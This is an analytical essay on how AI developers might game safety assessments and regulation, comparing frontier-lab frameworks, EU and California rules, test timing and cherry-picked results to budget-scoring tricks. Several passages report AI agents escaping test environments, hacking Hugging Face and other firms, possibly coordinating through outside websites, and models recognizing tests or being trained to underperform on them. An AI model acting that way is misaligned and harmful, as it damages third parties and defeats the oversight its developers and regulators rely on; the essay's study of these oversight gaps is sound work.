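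In Europe, the dispute is over an exemption in the AI Act for research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. In 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organizations' systems, some lawyers argued that the exemption covered such testing. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test in which an agent reaches outside systems. Andrš also warns that the act may bind developers of unreleased models.

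The lawyers made this argument after the incidents, so it isn't evidence that either company had arranged its tests to fit the exemption. But if regulators accept the argument, developers will have a reason to describe more of their internal work as testing.

The act also gives providers of general-purpose models already on the market before August 2, 2025 until August 2, 2027 to comply. A developer could therefore have gained two years by launching a few days earlier. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the cutoff, which suggests that the deadline did not determine its schedule. The extra time also has a practical purpose, since a company may not have kept the records the law now requires for a model it trained years ago. Without evidence that another developer rushed a launch, the cutoff date does not show that anyone deliberately timed a launch around it or found it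 convenient.

### Preview and experimental releases

A developer can also release a model and say that the real release comes later. Google put Gemini 2.5 Pro online on March 25, 2025, labeled it "experimental," and offered it free to the public within days. It did not publish a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests, until about three weeks later. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on all significant new public models.

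Google said it had not published a model card because the release was experimental. It described experimental releases as a limited way to put out a model, collect feedback and improve it before the full launch. It also said it had already tested the model for safety.

The explanation fairly describes what a preview is for, and Google had used the label on earlier models. But the risk to the public depends on how many people can use a model and what it can do, and the label changed neither. If a million people use a model for three weeks before the report appears, the report comes too late to inform their use during those weeks. Google tied the missing document to the label, so the label did affect the timing of disclosure. The evidence suggests that the label was convenient for Google, but nothing public shows that Google chose it to delay disclosure.

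Researchers could test for intent by comparing how long models stay in preview before and after a disclosure rule takes effect. If previews became longer and more widely available once only "full" releases required a report, convenience would be a less plausible explanation.

### How long testers get

Short testing makes a clean result less informative. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and testers have a 5 percent chance of finding it each working day. Their chance of finding it within n working days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

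| Time allowed | Chance of finding the ability |
|---|---|
| 5 working days | 23 percent |
| 21 working days (about a month) | 66 percent |
| 125 working days (about six months) | 99.8 percent |

The 5 percent figure is made up, and real testers find the obvious problems first. Even so, finding nothing in a week is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability that takes months to find.

The best-known cases of hurried testing involve OpenAI. In May 2024, its safety staff had about a week to test GPT-4o before the launch. A team member later told reporters that they completed the tests but that the timing was tight. In April 2025, testers of OpenAI's newer models said they had been given only days, whereas GPT-4 was tested for about six months. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had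 made its testing more efficient.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before the model's release that month. These accounts suggest that OpenAI shortened testing for convenience. A company racing to release its next model has a commercial reason to hurry whether or not it fears what testers would find, and nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI cut the time to hide a result.

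In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. In the example above, the full 30 days would give testers about a two-in-three chance of finding the hidden ability. But 30 days is the maximum, so testers could get less time. Because the framework is voluntary, a developer that dislikes it could decline to take part instead of looking for a way around it. The framework's terms are not evidence that any developer intends to exploit the time limit or finds it convenient.

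Time helps testers only if they also get information. METR published two reviews of the same Anthropic risk report in the fall of 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call theirs, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight" because they relied solely on the internal version of the report. The other drew on a much deeper investigation, in which a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). That team could check the company's claims against its internal data, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes could not do.

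A longer investigation also makes the findings more out of date by the time they are published. Anthropic's report described its models as of July 15, 2026, and METR's deeper review appeared on November 5, just over 16 weeks later. Anthropic faced the same tradeoff in its own testing. In 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones. That reason is practical, but the change also meant fewer assessments.

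### What six months of progress adds

A tax bill's score covers a stated ten years, but AI assessments are usually less clear about how long their conclusions last. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Just before a new report appears, readers may be relying on a description that is seven months old.

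Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the task time horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in m months. An earlier METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

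| Time since the assessment | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 7 months | 2-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |

A fixed interval therefore covers more change as progress speeds up. Three months now produce about as much growth as six did at the older pace. Horizons would have roughly doubled between Anthropic's coverage date and the day METR's review appeared.

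Suppose the best model at the time of an assessment has a horizon of ten hours, and a certain cyberattack would take an expert 80 hours to prepare. The assessors correctly conclude that the model would usually fail at it. Six months later, the best model has a horizon of about 32 hours and would still usually fail. A year after the assessment, the horizon is 100 hours and the best model would succeed more often than not, so the assessors' conclusion no longer holds.

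A tenfold longer horizon may barely change the risk if attackers still lack something else they need, such as access to the target, but the risk could jump if the longer tasks were the last obstacle. Risk also depends on how reliably models complete tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that horizons were about five times shorter when models had to succeed 80 percent of the time, so in the example the horizon at that standard would be about 20 hours after a year. The paper also found that models did much worse on messier, less structured tasks, and most real attacks are messier than a tidy software test.

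Capabilities also grow mostly from one model to the next. A released model does not get ten times better by itself in a year, although users may find better ways to run it. So an assessment of one model goes out of date more slowly than an assessment of everything a company is using. Anthropic's policy partly deals with this by requiring a separate analysis when a significantly more capable model appears between reports.

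Nobody can safely assume that the trend will continue, either. *METR Time Horizons* estimated in early 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

Some assessments explicitly cover later models. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 also considered the risk from near-future models, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 applied to future models within a specified scope. Limiting an assessment by scope can be more useful than limiting it by date, because if progress speeds up, a new model falls outside the scope sooner, while a six-month deadline doesn't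 change. However, the developer has to recognize when a model is outside the scope.

Anthropic introduced coverage dates on July 8, chose July 15 as the coverage date for its August 2026 report, and published the report on August 14, exactly 30 days later, the longest gap allowed. Anthropic said the gap would make it easier to be thorough without adding recent developments at short notice. CBO similarly needs a fixed baseline before it can score a bill. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the company had revealed a lot it did not have to, some of it alarming. The evidence is consistent with Anthropic choosing the date for convenience, and there is no sign that it did so to leave out a particular model.

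### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for stronger safeguards at a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress caused by AI itself, because the other dangers could then develop very quickly. The main test is whether the company will "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, with automated research plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

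Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, so its effective computing power grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low but said that the report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no." It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before being able to automate it fully. METR recommended publishing more leading indicators, which can reveal a change before its full effects appear.

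In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version it gave METR. There, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two."

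METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

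A published figure just below a threshold is a possible sign of bunching. But Anthropic did not change a model, a test or a release date to get it, so this was not a design-around. It described an uncertain estimate in the way that sounded safer, which was convenient for the company. The evidence that it meant to mislead is weak, since it gave the private figures to an outside evaluator and let that evaluator publish its criticism.

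METR's broader investigation covered the months after the report. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main analysis gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica notes. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. News reports such as AP (2026) gave a single figure, about twice as fast, much as Congress gets one number for a bill.

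Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, and the redactions help the company whatever its motive.

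Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project, went further than METR's review of the August report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she judged from the published assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She also explained why doubling the pace of progress is a demanding standard. Progress depends on computing power for experiments and training as well as on researchers' work, so AI might have to make researchers about ten times faster to double the overall pace. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at about 12 times. A threshold based on researchers' speed would therefore have produced a very different number from one based on progress in the models they build.

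### A trigger based on a forecast

Anthropic's statements to investors changed within about two weeks. Zinner compares three versions of the company's stock-market filing:

- **October 26:** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
- **November 2:** It added that this had happened before and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
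- **November 10:** It said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

The day before the last filing, the company published an assessment of its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the company's expected progress.

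A trigger should include forecasts because if developers had to wait for observed results, the safeguards would always come late. By the time tests show that models are improving faster, the research behind the improvement is months old and those models may already be helping with the next ones. For a similar reason, Congress scores a tax cut before passing it, since a cost measured ten years later couldn't help it decide whether to enact the cut.

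As with current-law and current-policy baselines in budget scoring, the same facts can meet the test or fail it depending on the comparison. Suppose progress without AI's help would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI keeps it at the old pace. AI has then doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's policy requires a doubling by both comparisons, so this case does not count. The company clarified this in July 2026, arguing that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating.

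A forecast also needs an end date. The policy is vaguer about this than budget law and does not specify how far ahead to look. Suppose a company estimates that AI speeds up its progress by a factor of 1.6 today and expects that factor to reach 1.8 in three months and 2 in six. The company meets the threshold if it looks six months ahead, but not if it looks only three months ahead. Zinner notes that the November filing doesn't specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or by when.

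A developer that wanted to avoid the threshold could therefore look only a short way ahead or choose a low forecast, and outsiders would struggle to object. CBO's forecasts can be wrong too, but CBO doesn't sponsor the bills it scores, and anyone can compare its estimate with the bill.

Anthropic used this freedom to say that it had met the threshold, relying on its expectations when it could have cited the uncertain evidence from its current models and said that it had not. That counts against the idea that it was gaming its own trigger in November. But it was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it a legal reason to warn investors about serious risks. Zinner found no separate announcement on its policy page or in its newsroom. We can't tell from the filing whether Anthropic's expectations or this legal reason mattered more.

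The statement's practical effect is also uncertain. The policy requires a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If the company has met the threshold only through models it expects to build, the requirement may not apply until one of them exists. Anthropic said in the November filing that it was still "evaluating the implications."

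## Checklists, selected tests and self-written safety rules

A checklist regime judges a developer by whether it has completed listed steps, such as testing a model and publishing the results. It is easier to enforce than a general duty to be safe, because an official can check whether a document exists. Suppose the list requires a developer to test each model's ability to help with biological weapons. The developer could run a test too weak to detect the ability, or run ten tests and publish only the most reassuring result. If it wrote the list itself, it could also change the rule before the model is ready.

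### What the EU and California ask for

The European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it is the standard way for a provider to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk write a safety framework and send the Commission a report on each model before the model goes on the market.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, notes that the law also bans misleading statements about compliance. The frameworks must deal with catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

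In May 2026, OpenAI published one document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to address both sets of rules (OpenAI, 2026). Its contents give a fair idea of the checklist. They cover how the company identifies and analyzes risks, decides which are acceptable, secures its models, reports incidents, consults outside experts and changes the framework itself.

| Step | What an official can check on paper | What takes more than paper |
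|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Whether it exists and covers the required topics | Whether following it would keep risks low |
| Rate each model's risk | Whether the developer published a rating | Whether the rating is right |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Which tests the developer reports | How hard the testers tried to bring out the ability |
| Report serious incidents | Whether reports arrive on time | Whether the developer missed or left out other incidents |

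The effort put into a test can change its result. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 20 percent of its tries, a tester who allows one try will probably see it fail, but one who allows ten has an 89 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as allowing repeated tries. It had disclosed the gap in an internal report and thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model's abilities.

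Incident reports have a similar weakness, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint, filed in November 2026, also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It says the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even a regulator with the power to demand records had trouble getting them. The Commission can also evaluate models itself.

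The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, but its heading cites California's laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not SB 53. No court has decided any of these claims. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the requirement.

SB 53 lets each developer decide what its safety rules contain. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, as saying "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Precise rules are easier to break than vague ones, so the law gives developers a reason to commit to less.

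Developers can also split their promises across documents. Anthropic and OpenAI both address SB 53 in documents separate from their main safety frameworks, so a promise that appears only in the main framework may be harder to enforce. There is no evidence that either company did this to avoid enforcement, and OpenAI's SB 53 document covers the risk of losing human control over a model, which its main framework does not.

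### Two disputes over OpenAI's wording

In February 2026, the Midas Project made its first accusation under SB 53, saying that OpenAI had released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment, meaning protection from a model that might deceive its developers or sabotage their work. OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), calls for these safeguards for models at the "High" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

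OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it was confident it had complied with the law. It interpreted the wording as requiring these safeguards only if the model also had "long-range autonomy," the ability to work independently for long periods. Indirect tests and the judgment of OpenAI's own experts suggested that the model did not. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

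The framework's text favors the critics' reading. Its table lists the risks of a High model in one column and the safeguards OpenAI must apply in another. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear only in the risks column, while the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use without that condition. OpenAI's reading has some logic, because the danger these safeguards address is much smaller if a model can't act alone for long. But the framework already allows for that argument, since it lists a lack of autonomous ability among the claims a report on safeguards can make. OpenAI instead explained its narrower reading in the safety report it released with the model. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that OpenAI acknowledges on page 29 of that report that the measures might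 not appear to meet the framework's standard.

The second dispute, in September 2026, was about missing risk tiers. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI had said it would give each new model a tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini found no tiers for any of OpenAI's major releases since then, including its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the law.

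OpenAI published other ratings, and gave Astra its highest rating for cybersecurity. But those ratings do not cover loss of control, so they can't replace the missing tier. This accusation is harder to answer than the first because it depends on whether a rating exists, not on how to read a sentence. No regulator or court appears to have found a violation in either case.

### Choosing which results to show

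A developer can follow every rule about how to run a test and still mislead people by choosing which results they see. The best-documented example comes from a ranking of general quality, not safety. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, the chance that a user prefers it is

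1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64 percent of comparisons.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let a few favored companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Singh and colleagues also entered their own models in the live ranking and found that a provider could gain even by submitting identical copies.

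The operator, LMArena, disputed the findings. It said it published scores only for models that companies released, and that the simulation treated choosing a better model as luck.

The size of the simulated gain supports the second point. With 3,000 votes, chance gives a score a standard deviation of about 6 points. The best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so luck would raise the best of ten identical copies by only about 10 points. A gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65, so most of the simulated gain came from real differences between versions. More votes after release would remove the gain from luck but not the gain from choosing a version voters liked. The ranking was still unfair to companies that could not test privately, and readers did not know how many versions had lost.

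In safety testing, a developer would gain by reporting its lowest score. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 60 percent on a test of dangerous abilities. A model's true level is 62 percent, and its results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single run has a 25 percent chance of falling below 60. If the developer can run the test ten times and report any one result, the chance that at least one falls below 60 is about 95 percent. There seems to be no public evidence that a developer has done this with a safety test, but a rule that requires only one result would not reveal it.

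Testing a model only once on each question can also hide unreliability. A model with a 97 percent chance of answering an easy question correctly on any one try has an 86 percent chance of being right on five independent tries in a row. For dangerous requests, occasional failures can matter more than average performance. A model that refuses such a request 99 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of complying at least once in 100 independent tries. Models may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

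### Developers that rewrite their own rules

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its current framework, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A missed safety requirement can lead to a looser one, as happened at Anthropic in October 2024. The company had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and one set of tests had not been designed to establish the safety margin its policy required. These lapses are known only because Anthropic disclosed them when it published a new policy, which doubled the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic gave the plausible explanation that its methods couldn't measure such a margin with confidence.

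Anthropic and OpenAI made larger changes in 2025 and 2026, in both directions:

| Date | Change | Effect | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion in its main framework | Looser | It does not fit the definition of severe harm |
| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires protection against theft by skilled insiders at one security level | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by many users is the greater danger |
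| February 2026 | Anthropic stops promising to hold back inadequately protected models whatever its rivals do | Looser | Pausing alone could leave careless developers in the lead |
| April 2026 | Anthropic lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews | Tighter | Stronger accountability |
| August 2026 | OpenAI requires closer monitoring of its most capable training runs | Tighter | It had underestimated a model that escaped |
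| November 2026 | Anthropic pauses the general release of new advanced models | Tighter | Safety measures need to keep pace with development |

OpenAI also changed its release rule in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now release a "high" one with suitable safeguards. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, whereas the new label describes what a model can do before OpenAI adds them.

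Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, eight days before first applying it, to Claude Opus 4. The standard had already excluded insiders working for the most sophisticated governments from the threats it covered, and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that a biological attack becomes much more likely if many people can use an unprotected model, and that a trick for getting around the safeguards would make this happen more easily than a theft would. The argument makes sense, but it would have made equal sense a year earlier. The approaching launch probably prompted the change, either because Anthropic could not meet the old standard or because staff only then studied it closely, but public information doesn't show which.

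The February 2026 change was more important. On February 10, Anthropic said its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain in writing how it had addressed misalignment risks. Anthropic published a report on those risks anyway, which counts against the idea that it was avoiding the requirement.

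Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) replaced the whole policy. The new policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes no unconditional promise to meet the industry-wide standard. Anthropic feared that careful developers would stop and careless ones would set the pace. It said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Less than nine months later, the company said it had met its threshold for faster research, at which point the old promise might have forced it to hold back a model. Congress similarly erased its PAYGO balances before the automatic cuts were due.

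Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticizes Anthropic for abandoning commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy inside Anthropic, thinks such specific commitments were a mistake in the first place. The research organization GovAI concludes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. A promise that everyone expects a company to abandon offers little protection, but a public promise puts some pressure on the company to keep it, because abandoning it would be embarrassing. The new policy gives up some of that pressure.

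OpenAI left the rule for its highest threshold, "Critical," unfinished. Its 2025 framework said that the company would "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra might already have reached it and that the framework was still being rewritten, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company was therefore deciding what the safeguards should be while a valuable product depended on them.

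OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold and stopped much of its other work on Astra, rather than simply lowering the standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring system aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behavior and adds about 20 percent to computing costs. A company interested only in appearances would have chosen something cheaper. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and described stronger safeguards for its release, which followed within days. Outsiders could not compare those safeguards with a standard that OpenAI had set before it had a Critical model.

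### Clauses that depend on competitors

Both companies' frameworks also contain rules that depend on what other developers do, but the rules work in opposite directions.

| | OpenAI's 2025 framework | Anthropic's 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | OpenAI applies its full safeguards | Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone |
| What a rival can change | If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own | If all rivals with highly capable models have strong safety measures, Anthropic must match them or delay |
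| Main condition | OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase the overall risk | Anthropic must have strong evidence about every such rival |

If two developers both had OpenAI's conditions, they could not take turns lowering their safeguards, because neither could go below the other. But a third developer without those conditions could set a low level, and the other two could then move down to just above it.

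Anthropic's rule has a different weakness. If two careful developers each wait for strong evidence that the other is safe, neither has to act first. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the rule applies and will have to use its judgment. The policy separately requires a delay when Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match its model, but that duty ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

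Neither company appears to have publicly used a rival's conduct to justify weaker safeguards for a particular model. Anthropic's latest decision was instead to pause general releases so that safety and security could keep up. Its chief executive announced the pause on November 30, 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), as reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company's policy allows it to pause whenever it sees fit. A voluntary pause can protect the public as well as a required one while it lasts, but the company can also end it at its own discretion.

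### Safety cases

The main alternative to a checklist is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer starts with an overall claim, such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe when our staff use it," and divides it into smaller claims. The developer then gives evidence for each smaller claim and explains why together they support the overall one. A weak test might satisfy a checklist, but a safety case requires the developer to explain what the test shows.

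Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) follows much of this pattern in its chapter on misalignment, which makes eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has detected. Anthropic supports this claim with four smaller ones, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how it trained these models, and direct tests of their behavior. The chapter also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than the company believes.

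Each of the four smaller claims is only that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely," while the claim they support is that it is "very unlikely." Weaker evidence can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if it doesn't all fail for the same reason. Suppose three tests each have a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7 percent. If one cause, such as a model that recognizes tests, accounts for all the errors, the chance is still 30 percent. A developer that wants a reassuring answer can treat related evidence as independent, and the mistake is hard to see in a long report.

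A company writing a safety case can also define the claim narrowly, leave out a danger or give most space to the objections it can answer. It may do this unintentionally if it already believes its model is safe and so doesn't look hard for gaps. METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research but found that the report's argument did not establish it.

There is also no clear point at which an unconvincing argument breaks a rule. Anthropic gave up fixed lists of safeguards for future models because it found them too rigid, and now asks for a "strong argument". It admits that developers may disagree about what counts as one. An official can show that a risk tier is missing, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI, but showing that an argument is too weak would be much harder.

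The result therefore depends on who judges the argument. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk report is adequate. For required outside reviews, the policy calls for reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and lets them publish their criticism. Anthropic chooses these reviewers, though its trust must approve them. The August report also includes a review by Claude. That review may catch errors in reasoning, but it isn't independent, because the report is about Claude models.

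## Whether the comparison holds and which remedies carry over

Legislators have used design-arounds for decades, but the clearest example in AI comes from a chip maker, not a developer. The claim that AI developers will behave like legislators therefore rests mostly on their incentives. No published work seems to set out that argument in full. It has five premises:

1. The party under assessment designs the thing that assessors judge.
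2. It knows in advance where the boundary lies.
3. A bad result costs it something.
4. A design-around costs it less than a real change would.
5. The assessor cannot correct for the design-around.

If all five conditions hold, the party gains from a design-around and nobody takes the gain away, so we should expect some good results to be misleading. This doesn't show that any company has done it. Developers with the incentive may still not act on it, because their staff care about the risks or fear the embarrassment of getting caught.

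### Testing the premises

Sponsors have complete control over a bill's text, so if they want a payment to fall on September 15, they write that date. Developers have less control over what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Developers can train a model to do worse on a particular test, but they can't set its general abilities to a chosen level. They do choose how much compute to use, when to release the model, what to call the release and often which tests to run. The first premise is therefore true of a model's schedule, packaging and testing, but only partly true of the model itself.

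Members of Congress know which day a budget window closes, but in AI the boundary may be a number, a launch date or a phrase such as "dramatic acceleration." Even a number can be ambiguous. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a law should count the operations that a developer repeats after a training run fails. Suppose a run needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations but crashes, and the developer has to repeat 2 × 10²⁴ of them. The run exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ only if the repeated work counts, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵. Some developers would stay well below the threshold to avoid the ambiguity. Others could pick whichever reading suited them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that regulators might then spend their time auditing training records without making anyone safer.

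A bad score can block a provision when 60 senators won't waive the rule. Crossing a compute threshold hurts a developer much less, since it can still sell the model after running the required tests. Finding out that a model is dangerous can hurt more, because it may delay a launch. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law triggered by dangerous properties would give developers "quite perverse incentives" not to look for them. A bill's sponsors can't avoid bad news this way, because CBO scores nearly every bill that a committee approves. Developers do sometimes report results that look bad for them. Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold, and OpenAI rated Astra as "Critical." But each company had a large say in what its result would require, which made the admission less damaging.

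Getting around a budget rule is usually cheap. Collecting a $3 billion fee a month early costs the companies that pay it a little interest, while actually saving $3 billion means cutting a program or raising a tax. In AI, the cost depends on the method. Calling a release a preview or reporting the best of several test runs costs almost nothing. Staying below a compute threshold is expensive for leading developers, and running the required tests is usually cheaper.

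CBO's analysts can usually see from a bill's text that it was designed to get around the scoring rules, but they have to score it as written. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model below the compute threshold but may never learn that it should. Outside evaluators can criticize a company's reasoning, as METR did with Anthropic's February 2026 report, but their opinion does not replace the company's.

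The argument is therefore strongest when a developer writes a test, runs it and decides which results to publish, and weakest for a compute threshold that a regulator can override.

### Differences between the two fields

Congress can waive its own budget rules, so it doesn't always need to work around them. In 2015 it used timing shifts to find a few billion dollars, but in 2025, with trillions at stake, it changed the baseline and erased the PAYGO balances. AI developers can also rewrite their own safety frameworks, but they can't waive the AI Act or California's SB 53. We should therefore expect them to rewrite their own rules and work around rules set by others. The few documented cases fit that pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI revised their frameworks, while Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit export controls it could not change.

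Developers also face outside pressure that doesn't depend on any threshold, so a developer that satisfies every written rule can still be questioned about its conduct. In a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), OpenAI was asked when it learned that its agents might have used other websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. It was also questioned over releasing Astra, a model it acknowledged would be harder to monitor, only weeks after its agents had hacked other firms. Such a letter doesn't compel a developer to answer.

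The harm from gaming is different too. If a timing shift hides $3 billion, Congress can raise the money later, with interest, but nobody can reverse the deaths from a biological attack. A budget rule that sponsors evade one time in 20 might still be a good rule, but that failure rate could be unacceptable for a test meant to catch the most dangerous models. The damage is also harder to measure. The 2015 change to pension premiums was worth $2.6 billion, but no one can put a similar figure on a weak safety test, because most models that wrongly pass it will never cause a disaster.

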